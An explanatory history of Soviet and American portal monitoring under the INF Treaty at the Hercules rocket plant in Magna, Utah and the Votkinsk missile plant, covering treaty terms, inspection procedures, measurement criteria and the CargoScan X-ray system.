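# Soviet Portal Monitors at the Hercules Rocket Plant in Magna, Utah, 1988–2001

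## Why the INF Treaty put inspectors at factory gates

From July 1988 to May 2001, Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived in Utah and monitored the gate of a rocket motor plant run by the American company Hercules. The plant was in Magna, a small industrial town about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. Over the same years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people in the Urals. Both teams had the right to be there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987.

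Under this arrangement, called portal monitoring, resident foreign inspectors check around the clock what leaves a plant, but they do not go inside. Any cargo large enough to be or hold a banned missile, or that missile's longest stage, has to leave through a single exit, the portal. (A stage is a section of a missile with its own rocket motor, which drops away when its fuel is spent.) The first teams, 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 22 Soviets at Magna, arrived on 2 July 1988, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. This is a chapter of the official history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), the US Defense Department agency that ran American inspections and escorted Soviet inspectors. Neither country had previously agreed to 24-hour foreign inspection of its arms plants. Hercules Plant No. 1 became the only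 American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to the next part of the history, *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

### What the treaty banned, and what satellites could check

The treaty, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, required each side to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never have such missiles again. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which follow an arc for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which fly on aerodynamic lift like an aircraft. It did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1977. In 1979 NATO decided to station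 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to negotiate in the meantime.

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles by the end of May 1991. The treaty expired in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. The National Security Archive marked the occasion with records of the 1987 negotiations in *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

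The destruction of existing missiles was easier to verify than the permanent ban on producing new ones. Each side declared what missiles it had and where they were, and the other side's inspectors watched crews burn, blow up or crush them. But a missile built secretly after 1988 would not appear in any declaration.

The two governments could verify some of the treaty's terms by "national technical means", the treaty's term for a country's own instruments for observing the other from outside. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which explained the treaty to the Senate, gives as examples reconnaissance satellites, the ships and aircraft that followed Soviet missile tests, and a large radar in Alaska. Such instruments suit a ban on flight tests because the tests happen in the open. A factory is harder to monitor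 this way because workers assemble the missile under a roof, and it leaves in a closed launch canister inside a railcar. A satellite may still be of some use if the plant has shut down, because any traffic would look suspicious. But if the plant still makes a legal missile that travels in a similar canister and railcar, satellite images show only that the plant is busy.

### The missile that looked like the SS-20

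The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not limit. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and their canisters and the railcars that carried them out were similar in size and weight. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the chief difference was that the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage of 3.07 metres. The closed canisters hid these differences, so the Americans at Votkinsk later got an X-ray system and the right to open a few canisters a year.

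The problem surfaced late in the talks. The best evidence on the sequence is *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), a staff history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the agency's executive secretary circulated to other departments. The United States had proposed continuous monitoring of declared facilities in March 1987, when both sides still expected to keep 100 warheads each on the longer-range missiles. In July Gorbachev accepted the elimination of the whole class. Once the two sides had also agreed to stop production and flight tests, the Americans thought they no longer needed monitors at factories.

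In October, shortly before a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow, the Soviet side disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable", and that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. This made it hard to confirm that first stages built for the SS-25 were not going into new SS-20s, so the Soviet negotiators returned to the American idea and proposed that the United States monitor the portal at Votkinsk.

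Other accounts give the Americans more of the initiative. *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, published by the National Academies Press, says the American side "particularly" insisted on portal monitoring, and press reports from November 1987 describe inspectors at Votkinsk as a US demand. These accounts are broadly consistent with the earlier version once the dates are considered. The Americans had the idea in the spring and dropped it in the summer, the Soviets revived it in October, and by November the Americans would hardly have signed without it. The history that Staples circulated is the most detailed on who moved when and deserves the most weight on that question.

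The negotiators also allowed for the SS-25 in the treaty without naming it. Article VI lets each country produce a longer-range missile with one stage that resembles a stage of a banned missile, provided that it makes no second stage of this kind. The limit of one presumably matters because the SS-20 had only two stages. A country allowed to imitate both could have produced something very close to an SS-20 under another name.

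The treaty also made it easier to monitor missile bases by satellite. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles out, so that American satellites could look for SS-20s among them. The Soviets had six hours to comply and had to leave the missiles on view until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted at most three years, though, and did not cover the factory.

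### Article XI, paragraph 6

Article XI, paragraph 6 gives each country the right to monitor a missile factory in the other. Subparagraph (a) covers any plant where a country does the final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage that looks like a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant fell under it because of the SS-25. The United States had no such plant, so subparagraph (b) required it to open "an agreed former missile production facility" where it had once made the banned ballistic missiles. The paragraph names both Votkinsk and Hercules Plant No. 1.

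Each country therefore monitored one site. The number of monitored sites was less fixed in the Soviet Union than in the United States, because subparagraph (a) applies to "any facility". A second Soviet plant that assembled SS-25s would also have had to accept American monitors.

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Monitoring could begin 30 days later and continue until 13 years after the treaty took effect. Within six months, the host country had to enable the inspecting country to set up a permanent monitoring system at the plant. The treaty's Inspection Protocol, which set out inspectors' rights, limits and procedures, allowed up to 30 inspectors at each gate, compared with ten on an ordinary short-notice inspection. At least two inspectors on any team had to speak the host country's language.

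The monitoring could also end early. If neither country assembled a lookalike missile for 12 consecutive months after the treaty's second year, both lost the right to monitor, and both regained it if assembly started again. Only the Soviet Union assembled such a missile, so whether the clause applied depended only on assembly at Votkinsk. If the Soviets had stopped making SS-25s in June 1990, their inspectors would have had to leave Utah a year later, and the Americans would have had to leave Votkinsk.

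The explanation in the White House message words this rule differently. Under that wording, if "a Party" goes 12 months without assembling a lookalike, neither side may monitor that party's plants. Taken literally, this would have closed the Soviet post at Magna in mid-1991, because the United States never assembled a lookalike, and left the American post at Votkinsk open. But the treaty text bound the two governments, and they followed it in practice. Monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

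### Why an American plant had to open

On verification grounds alone, the Soviet Union had a weaker case for a post in America than the United States had for one in the Soviet Union, because no American plant assembled a missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile. But the treaty was built on reciprocity, so whatever one side could do on the other's territory, the other could do in return.

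Virtually all rights and duties under the treaty were mutual, according to the Federation of American Scientists text, so any arrangement at one plant had consequences at the other. The planning visits were also reciprocal. American officials went to Votkinsk on 4 and 5 February 1988, and two weeks later Vladimir Sadovnikov, general director of the Votkinsk Production Association, was in Utah to discuss site preparations and access to medical facilities.

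The United States had already reduced its inspection demands because the Soviets would gain the same rights. Earlier in 1987 it wanted the right to inspect suspect sites, meaning any place in either country where missiles might be hidden. The Soviets were claiming in public that their own proposals would open any American military base or factory to inspection. After July the US government weighed the value of such inspections against the prospect of Soviet inspectors in sensitive facilities and on private property in the United States and, as Staples records, settled for inspections short of "anywhere, anytime". Neither government would let the other's inspectors much closer to a production line than the gate. The final treaty exempted missile production plants from every kind of on-site inspection except portal monitoring, an exemption the United States had insisted on for reasons of national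 security.

### How the choice fell on Hercules

Hercules Plant No. 1 was one of several rocket motor plants in a large complex called the Bacchus Works. It made motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987, six months before the treaty was signed. Hercules produced both of the missile's stages there, which was enough to make the plant a missile factory under the treaty, because Article VII counts the longest stage as a complete missile when a ballistic missile is stored or moved in separate stages. Hercules still made stages for other missiles at the plant, so Soviet inspectors would have traffic to check.

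OSIA's official history is inconsistent about who picked the plant. According to one passage, the United States "designated" it for the sake of reciprocity, but according to another a few pages later, the Soviet Union "chose" it. The treaty uses the word "agreed", which means that neither side could choose the plant alone but doesn't show who suggested it.

When Secretary of State George Shultz met Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in Geneva on 23 November 1987, the main remaining obstacle was a Soviet demand for an American site "comparable" to Votkinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Shultz, Shevardnadze Hold ‘Constructive’ Talks*. The Soviets had asked for a San Diego plant that made cruise missiles for launch from both land and sea, but the United States refused. Shultz told reporters on the way to Geneva that he would offer another site, which seemed likely to involve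 ballistic missiles such as the Pershing II. The treaty, signed fifteen days after the meeting, named Magna as the site.

The United States most likely offered Hercules and the Soviet Union accepted it in place of San Diego, so "designated" is probably more accurate than "chose". This is an inference, because the Los Angeles Times report does not name the plant Shultz had in mind, but it fits the treaty's wording. Subparagraph (b) covers only plants that made ballistic missiles, so a cruise missile plant could not have qualified.

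The switch from San Diego to Magna favored Washington. San Diego was the closer match to Votkinsk, because each plant had made both a banned missile and a similar permitted one. At Magna, the banned production line had already closed. The Soviets got a post formally equal to the American one, with the same limit on inspectors and the same 13-year term, but at a plant where there was much less to learn.

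### The bodies that ran it

Neither government had experience with this kind of inspection, and both needed people to run it. OSIA was created on 15 January 1988, five weeks after the signing. In February its director, General Lajoie, set up a separate directorate for portal monitoring under two colonels, Douglas Englund and George Connell. The directorate had to manage the American team at Votkinsk and the escorts at Magna. Escorts, which the treaty calls "in-country escorts", are people the inspected party names to accompany and assist inspectors. At each plant they had to include representatives of the plant, so Hercules had its own people in the group.

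Questions and disputes about carrying out the treaty went to the Special Verification Commission, a US–Soviet body that met in Geneva whenever either side asked. The commission could also agree on technical changes to inspection procedures without further US Senate approval. It needed that power because the treaty left much of the detail open. The two countries did not sign their full set of procedures and equipment rules, the Memorandum of Agreement, until 21 December 1989, when Soviet inspectors had already been at the Hercules gate for almost eighteen months.

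## How Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules plant

Hercules Plant No. 1 covered 185 acres (75 hectares) inside the larger Bacchus Works. In the spring of 1988, Hercules and OSIA began enclosing it with a double chain-link fence nine feet high and two miles long. The US government built a new road out of the plant, called the portal road, and the Soviets received the land beside it for their post. Hercules went on making rocket motors inside the fence. On average, 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles went in and out each week, according to the OSIA history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

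Section IX of the Inspection Protocol, which the State Department reproduces in full, set the rules for the site's layout. The host country had to maintain an agreed perimeter and name one portal, with at most one road and one rail line, no more than 50 metres apart. It could keep up to two other exits for smaller vehicles. The Magna portal had a road but no railway, and Hercules kept both extra exits. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and only after the Americans had told the inspectors.

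Vehicles entered the plant freely. The inspectors had to stay outside, so they relied entirely on the fence and its three openings to establish that no Pershing II motors were leaving.

### Shifts, patrols and a building flown from the Soviet Union

Colonel Anatoly Samarin led the first team. He and his 21 colleagues toured the fence, exits and portal on the day they arrived. Samarin delayed the start of monitoring until 5 July out of respect for the 4 July holiday, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, which also covers Magna. The inspectors first lived in a Salt Lake City apartment complex, according to the Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors*. In April 1989 they moved to permanent housing in West Jordan, about eight miles from Magna.

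Samarin told The New York Times that his inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. If he meant one day on and three days off, five or six of the 22 were on duty at any time. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, they observed or inspected every vehicle that left through the portal or the two other exits, and patrolled the fence at random times, usually on foot.

The two governments later defined these patrols narrowly. The inspectors had to tell the Americans before setting out. They could check that the fence was intact, that the Americans had not altered or repaired it without agreement, and that nobody had moved anything over or through it, or tried to. They could not use a patrol to study the buildings on the other side.

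The team leader changed about every two months. According to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, nine men filled 18 terms between July 1988 and May 1991, when Samarin began his fourth. The Soviet side decided when to rotate its inspectors but had to give seven days' notice and the inspectors' names. Because the same officers kept returning, the Americans often dealt with someone who already knew the plant and its routines.

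At first the inspectors had almost no equipment. They judged vehicles by eye and, when unsure of a vehicle's size, used a measuring tape and a fixed measuring rod. Their building arrived by air in late July 1988 as four prefabricated modules, along with two small booths for the other exits. American officials examined the cargo at the airport. In early October crews set the modules on concrete foundations beside the portal road, and the American escorts, with Soviet help, installed the wiring, backup generators and monitoring equipment. By mid-October the Soviets were watching the traffic from inside the building, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

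Section IX allowed the Soviets up to three buildings for a data centre and headquarters, with 150 square metres of floor space in total, and a warehouse of up to 500 square metres. They used only one building for the data centre and headquarters. It stayed at the plant until 2001, when workers moved it to Wendover, Utah, according to *Russian Inspection Station*, a short history of the building. The portal eventually also had the Soviet warehouse, an American inspection building and a shelter where inspectors could examine a vehicle out of the weather.

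According to one passage in OSIA's history, the Soviets were using their data centre by mid-October 1988, but another passage says their equipment was not in place and working for more than a year. Both can be right if the second passage refers to the complete system. The traffic lights, gate switches and television cameras went in over the first year. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in June 1989 the Soviets were relying on four television cameras at Magna, while the Americans had 28 at Votkinsk.

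Even the full system was simple. A television camera let inspectors measure a truck from indoors. Infrared and magnetic sensors detected vehicles, and other sensors showed whether the gates were open. The inspectors had a personal computer, a printer and a video recorder for keeping records. As a vehicle left, the sensors signalled to the data centre in turn that the gate had opened, that the vehicle had entered the monitoring area, that it had reached the stretch of road set aside for inspection, and that it had gone.

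Infrared sensors at the two smaller exits compared each vehicle's length and height with preset limits and alerted the data centre if the vehicle exceeded either. The inspectors then used a screen to compare the vehicle with a rod at the roadside, or went out and measured it with a tape. If it could hold a cargo large enough to need checking, they sent it to the portal.

### Which cargoes counted, and what changed in 1989

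The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that left the plant. Under Section IX, a vehicle could leave without further inspection if it was too small or too light to be carrying the longest stage of the host country's banned missile. For the United States, this was the first stage of the Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter and weighed 4.15 tonnes.

If the Americans declared that a vehicle held a missile stage of at least that size and weight, the inspectors could weigh and measure the stage's shipping container and image the contents with equipment such as an X-ray machine. They could also have a container opened and look inside, but only eight times a year.

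The 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, available in full from the Federation of American Scientists, changed most of the monitoring arrangements at Magna. It lowered the length criterion from 3.68 to 3.25 metres and left the diameter at 1.02 metres. The text gives no reason for the change, but the new length was 43 centimetres, or about 12 percent, below that of the real stage, so it probably served as a safety margin. A Pershing II motor that had been shortened slightly or shipped without one of its end parts would still have met the criterion.

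They also agreed not to weigh vehicles at Magna. Instead, the Americans would open for inspection every departing vehicle that could hold a cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. This meant opening more vehicles than the original rule required, such as large trucks full of empty packing crates, which weighing could have shown were too light to hold a Pershing II motor. Either government could end the arrangement with six months' notice and return to weighing, provided the two had agreed on the scales.

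In a similar exchange, the Soviets agreed not to install an X-ray machine at Magna. In return, they could see and measure every missile stage that met the new size criterion, without the limit of eight a year. Either side could cancel this agreement too, but the Soviets would then have kept their right to see and measure the stages for at least nine months, or until their X-ray equipment was working if that took longer.

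Both exchanges let the Soviets inspect directly instead of through an instrument, which probably benefited them. The memorandum limited any Soviet imaging system to a resolution no better than 10 millimetres, whereas an inspector standing beside an open container could see the motor and measure it with a tape. The disadvantage for the Americans was having to open far more containers. At Votkinsk, the Americans kept their right to use X-rays, and the equipment there was much more elaborate.

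These rules became formal in December 1989, but the inspectors may have followed some of them earlier. According to the State Department, the two sides resolved many of the open questions about inspections at the first session of the Special Verification Commission and agreed to follow those decisions until they could sign a document.

### One truck at the portal

Annex V of the memorandum gives the exact steps for a vehicle leaving Magna, for example when Hercules ships a motor that is more than 3.25 metres long and more than 1.02 metres in diameter for a missile the treaty permits.

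At least 30 minutes before the truck reaches the portal, the Americans tell the inspectors when to expect it and that it carries a missile stage above the size criterion. The truck drives to the portal at no more than 10 kilometres an hour. The light there is normally red, and only one vehicle may be in the portal area at a time. The driver halts at the stop line. Inspectors make any other request of the driver through the American escort.

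The inspectors look the truck over and measure its length and height by television camera, or by hand if necessary. Because the Americans have declared a large stage, they must also open the truck. The inspectors look inside, then view the motor and measure its length and diameter. If the motor is in a shipping container, the Americans open that as well. The inspectors may not damage the motor, and they must follow the plant's safety rules. A photograph in the OSIA history shows them in anti-static suits, examining a rocket motor that has just left the plant. Another, from the Federation of American Scientists, shows them measuring a motor's diameter.

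The inspectors could also examine any other container or covered object on the truck that was large enough to hide a second stage of the same size. Otherwise, an illegal motor could have been hidden beside a declared, legal one.

According to the Federation of American Scientists text, American escorts watched the inspectors and confirmed their measurements. An inspector and an escort signed any data meant for the monthly report. After the inspection, the inspectors turned the light green and the truck left.

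Within three days of the end of each month, the Soviet team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. The report had to be factual. It stated how many vehicles had left through the portal with a declared stage of the relevant size, and included the measurements and any photographs. The Americans could add written comments. The team leader and one of the escorts signed the report, and each country kept a copy. Because its own representative had signed, neither government could easily dispute the figures later.

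Most vehicles could leave much more quickly. A vehicle too small to hold a cargo of the relevant size could use any of the three exits once the inspectors had observed it. Passenger cars and minibuses using the two smaller exits did not need even this check.

There was also an exception for specially equipped vehicles carrying explosives, including nitroglycerin transporters. The Soviets could measure each type of vehicle once. After that, the Americans gave 30 minutes' notice before one arrived, the inspectors identified it from the information they already had, and it drove through without stopping, presumably for safety. This was a weak point in the system because the inspectors had to trust that a vehicle they recognised from outside was carrying the usual load for its type.

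### Who had to prove what

If the Americans declared that a truck that could hold a Pershing II stage was not carrying a stage of that size, the truck went through a different check. It waited at the stop line in the open or, if the Americans preferred, went into the inspection building. The inspectors could look into the cargo area and measure what was there without any grounds for suspicion. A false declaration would have gained the Americans little, because the Soviets could look inside the truck in either case.

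The inspectors could usually settle the matter by looking. If they could see or measure that nothing in the truck was large enough to be or hold a Pershing II first stage, they had to let the truck leave. But if, for example, they found a closed crate four metres long and a metre and a half wide, and the escort said it held machine parts, paragraph 13(c) of Section IX required the Americans to demonstrate that it did not hold a rocket motor.

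Section IX does not prescribe a method. For short-notice inspections at former missile sites, the Inspection Protocol mentions partly removing a cover, measuring or weighing the object, or "other methods", according to the copy held by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans could presumably have done the same at Magna, for instance by lifting a crate's lid just far enough to show a lathe inside.

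Requiring the Americans to show that a sealed crate was harmless suited both sides. The inspectors were not allowed to open the crate themselves, so they could have proved little about its contents. The Americans knew what was inside and could choose the least revealing way to show that it was harmless. The requirement applied only to objects above a fixed size, so the Soviets could not demand an explanation of every box that left the plant.

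The inspectors had little power if the Americans failed to satisfy them. They controlled the traffic light, but the Americans opened and closed the gates. The inspectors could ask for a clarification through the escort and, if that did not help, have the Americans photograph the object. An unresolved question went into the report with the photographs, and the Soviet government could then take it to the Special Verification Commission. In practice the team leaders at Magna dealt with minor problems themselves. Samarin met the head of OSIA's detachment, Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, every day in the first weeks, and the two sides later held weekly meetings.

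### Three cargoes

Three hypothetical missile stages show how the size criterion worked. For the original rule, each is assumed to be at least as heavy as the Pershing II's first stage.

| Length × diameter of the stage | Meets the original criterion (3.68 × 1.02 m) | Meets the 1989 criterion (3.25 × 1.02 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.40 × 1.10 m | No | Yes |
| 5.00 × 0.90 m | No | No |
| 3.70 × 1.05 m | Yes | Yes |

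The stage of 3.40 by 1.10 metres is wide enough under both rules but too short under the first. From December 1989 the Americans had to declare it, and the Soviets could view and measure it. They would have found that it was 28 centimetres shorter and 8 centimetres wider than a Pershing II first stage, and let it leave the plant. The memorandum changed which stages the inspectors could examine but did not make any more stages illegal.

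The stage of 3.70 by 1.05 metres meets both criteria and is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a banned stage. Its length differs from the Pershing II stage's by about half a percent and its diameter by just under 3 percent. Under the memorandum, inspectors' measurements of treaty missiles could differ from the declared figures by up to 3 percent. By that standard, inspectors could not have told the two stages apart by measurement alone. They would have had to judge by appearance, which made their right to see every large stage particularly useful.

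The stage of 5.00 by 0.90 metres is long but too narrow, so no reduction in the length criterion would have covered it. The truck carrying it might still have had to be opened, because the rule for vehicles depended on what they could hold, and a truck with room for a five-metre motor would often have had room for a Pershing II stage. But the inspectors would have seen at once that the motor was too narrow, and they had no right to examine it further. If the cargo space was less than 1.02 metres wide or high, the truck could have left unopened through one of the smaller exits.

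The 0.90-metre limit was adequate for the Pershing II, because a stage 1.02 metres across cannot fit into a smaller space. But the treaty also banned missiles that nobody had yet designed. If Hercules had made a slimmer motor for a new missile in the banned range, the motor would have been illegal, but the inspectors at the portal would have had no right to examine it.

The Pershing II's second stage was also too small to trigger inspection at the portal. It had the same diameter as the first but was only 2.47 metres long, well below even the 1989 criterion. Under a minute that the two governments agreed in Geneva in May 1988, Soviet inspectors making short-notice inspections elsewhere in the United States could examine any container or vehicle large enough to hold a second stage. At the Hercules portal, the size criterion was based only on the longest stage. A newly made second stage would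 have violated the treaty, yet it could have left Magna in a small truck without being opened. However, the United States could not have assembled a Pershing II from second stages alone, and any new first stage from the plant would have had to pass the inspectors at the portal.

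## How American inspectors monitored Votkinsk, and the X-ray dispute of 1990

The Soviet inspectors in Utah were looking for a motor that Hercules had stopped making. At Votkinsk, however, finished missiles were still leaving the plant, each in a closed canister inside a railcar, and the American inspectors had to establish that every one was a permitted SS-25 and not a banned SS-20. They could not tell from the canister's size, because the SS-25's canister was large enough to carry an SS-20, according to *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990), a US Air Force thesis on supplying the American post.

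### Twenty centimetres inside a closed canister

The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but inspectors could not easily count them because the Soviets opened a canister only at the front, and from there it was hard to see past the third stage. The Americans therefore concentrated on the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. In *The INF Treaty*, OSIA's director, Lajoie, described the two second stages as within six inches of being identical, but these lengths differ by 20 centimetres, or nearly eight inches.

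That difference was large enough to measure reliably, even with the permitted measuring error of 3 percent. If an SS-20 stage measured 3 percent too long and an SS-25 stage 3 percent too short, the results would be 2.96 and 2.98 metres, so the SS-25 stage would still measure longer. But it was difficult to measure a stage through the walls of a railcar and a canister.

At missile bases, the 1989 Memorandum of Agreement (Federation of American Scientists copy) let inspectors use another method, comparing the neutrons coming from a canister with reference readings from known SS-25s. The neutrons presumably came from the warheads. Missiles left Votkinsk without warheads, so a neutron detector at the factory gate would have detected little.

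Lajoie said the Americans wanted to rule out the possibility that Votkinsk was still assembling SS-20s and hiding them inside sleeves made to look like SS-25s. He conceded that this was not the most likely way to cheat at the one Soviet plant where 30 Americans lived outside the gate. Their presence was part of the reason the scheme was unlikely. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) said it was unclear why anyone would hide a less capable missile inside a more capable one. One possible motive is that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

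### From the gate to the X-ray machine

The Votkinsk portal had one rail line and one road, and the plant used no other exit. The memorandum set the size criterion at 14 metres, compared with 3.25 metres at Magna, because whole missiles left Votkinsk. The Soviets had to open every railcar at least 14 metres long, and every road vehicle with a cargo section at least that long, so that the inspectors could look inside. Anything shorter went through once the inspectors had recorded its dimensions. The inspectors did not weigh vehicles.

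This left a gap, since the Soviets could have shipped the two stages of an SS-20 out separately in short railcars. But the gap probably mattered little because Votkinsk, as Lajoie explained, was an assembly plant, and other factories sent it the rocket motors and canisters. The Soviets could have bypassed the American inspectors by sending the parts directly to another site and assembling SS-20s there in secret.

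As the Americans did at Magna, the Soviets gave 30 minutes' notice of a long vehicle and stated whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. Infrared sensors beside the track measured the railcar as it passed. If the Soviets had declared a missile, the inspectors entered the railcar and measured the canister's length and diameter by hand. Even when a railcar went outside the gate only to turn round, two inspectors stayed with it until it was back in the plant.

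Next, the Americans X-rayed missiles inside closed railcars with a system called CargoScan. Its linear accelerator produced X-rays powerful enough to pass through a railcar, a canister and part of a missile. The Los Angeles Times put CargoScan's cost at between $6 million and $14 million. The Soviets moved the railcar into position, and the Americans attached it to a mechanism that pulled it slowly past a narrow beam. Markers on the outside of the railcar showed the Americans where to switch the beam on and off.

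The two governments had limited the image to what the Americans needed to measure the length of the SS-25's second stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the memorandum, the image covered the stage's 307-centimetre cylindrical part, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, but left out a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle of the missile. The Americans saw only a strip at the top and a strip at the bottom, which included the four points where the ends of the motor casing began to curve inwards. The distance between those points gave the length of the stage.

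Each pixel represented 7.2 millimetres, so the difference between an SS-25 and an SS-20 would have been about 28 pixels wide. The section to be imaged was 3.39 metres long and took about 20 seconds to pass the beam at the agreed speed. The missing middle band contained most of the solid fuel. According to the Los Angeles Times, a powerful enough scan could have revealed details of the motor and even the composition of its fuel.

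The Soviets did not have to trust the Americans to stay within these limits:

- The Americans had to notify them before switching the machine on, even for a test.
- The Soviets could measure the strength of the X-rays with their own instruments.
- They could cover the rest of the missile with a shield, and they placed radiation detectors on the railcar to show where the beam had fallen.
- If the image took in too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and scan again.

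An inspector and an escort signed two paper copies of each image for the monthly report. If the machine broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan. But if the Soviets or events beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, the memorandum required the railcar to stay until the machine worked again.

### What eight openings a year could deter

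Until CargoScan was running, the Americans' best check was their right to have eight canisters opened each year. The limit of eight applied to openings, not to X-rays, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The Americans could X-ray every missile. The memorandum defined the year as 12 months from the treaty's entry into force, so the count restarted every 1 June.

The deterrent effect of eight openings depended on how many missiles left the plant and how many of those were banned. If a hypothetical 60 missiles left in a year, one of them a banned SS-20, and inspectors opened eight at random, they would have an 8 in 60 chance, or 13 percent, of catching it. This assumes that an opening always reveals an SS-20.

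With more banned missiles, it is easier to work out the chance of missing them all. Suppose there are five. The first escapes if it is among the 52 that the inspectors leave closed, a chance of 52/60. If it does, 51 closed places remain among 59 missiles, so the second escapes with a chance of 51/59, and so on:

52/60 × 51/59 × 50/58 × 49/57 × 48/56 = 0.48

The chance of catching at least one of the five is therefore 52 percent. The general formula is

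P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of missiles that leave, k the number of banned ones, n the number of openings, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The assumption that opening a canister always reveals an SS-20 was too optimistic at first. Lajoie said the Americans were still negotiating over an instrument to insert into the canister and measure the second stage, and the memorandum of December 1989 left that equipment to be agreed later. The last column below therefore uses a 50% chance, again only for illustration, that an inspector who looks into a canister holding a banned missile recognises it.

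| Banned missiles among 60 | Chance of catching at least one if every opening reveals a swap | Chance if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 52% | 30% |
| 10 | 79% | 51% |

These odds would have deterred a government that wanted a useful number of missiles more than one that wanted a handful. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s under the treaty, so ten new ones would have restored only about 1.5 percent of the old force, at a 79 percent risk of discovery. Spreading the cheating out would not have helped much, because sending out one banned missile a year for 13 years would have carried an 84 percent chance that an opening revealed at least one. A single discovery would have proved a violation, since the treaty allowed no SS-20s once the Soviets had destroyed the old ones.

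The formula also does not account for the Soviets' ability to count the openings. Once the Americans had used their eighth, they could not open another missile until the next 1 June. If the inspectors chose their eight at random from 60 missiles, an average of about six would leave after the last opening, and the Soviets could have waited until then to cheat. The Americans could have saved one opening until the end of May, but then they might never have used it.

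CargoScan removed the problem by checking every missile. That is why the US government, according to the Federation of American Scientists, did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without the machine.

### Five officers and up to 23 contractors

Most of the American inspectors worked for a private company. Just after the treaty was signed, a small task force of the Joint Chiefs of Staff planned how to carry it out. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recommended contractors for Votkinsk because he had instructions to keep the new inspection agency small and because the post would be permanent. In June 1988 the Hughes Technical Services Company, a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, won a $1.8 million contract, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hughes could supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors allowed on the site.

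Hughes still had to hire and train its people, so teams from OSIA did the monitoring for the first six or seven weeks. The company's first employees arrived in mid-August 1988, and all 23 were there within a month. They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Hughes ran the equipment, the warehouse and the kitchen. About five OSIA officers supervised the post and dealt with the plant and the Soviet escorts. An OSIA site commander was in charge, so decisions about the treaty stayed with the government. For the first 16 months, the two colonels who led the portal monitoring directorate, Douglas Englund and George Connell, alternated as site commander every three or four weeks. Both spoke Russian and had been military attachés in Moscow.

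Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove their case. The work was mostly waiting. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse whom Hughes sent to Votkinsk in February 1991, also stood 12-hour watches several times a week in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. In a letter printed in the Federation of American Scientists text, she described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, the Soviets often refused, and an escort always went with them. Relations could still be close, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages that began at the Votkinsk post.

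The post was expensive and difficult to supply. Installing and running it cost more than $10 million between June 1988 and July 1989. Trembley cites an OSIA estimate of $12.4 million for the monitoring system, excluding research and testing. In January 1989 the US Air Force made ten cargo flights to deliver furniture and equipment to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where it was minus 38 degrees Fahrenheit and the snow was three to four feet deep. The Americans also had to bring in almost everything they consumed, because local suppliers could not reliably provide even common foods of the quality they expected.

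### How treatment in Utah affected treatment in the Urals

Each government had inspectors living under the other's control, which gave both a reason to be accommodating and a means of pressure. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently raised the treatment of their inspectors at Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When Englund and Connell were back in the United States, they often flew to Utah to see for themselves what was happening. These visits let them check complaints before answering them and gave them a good idea of what the Soviets might ask for, or refuse, at Votkinsk.

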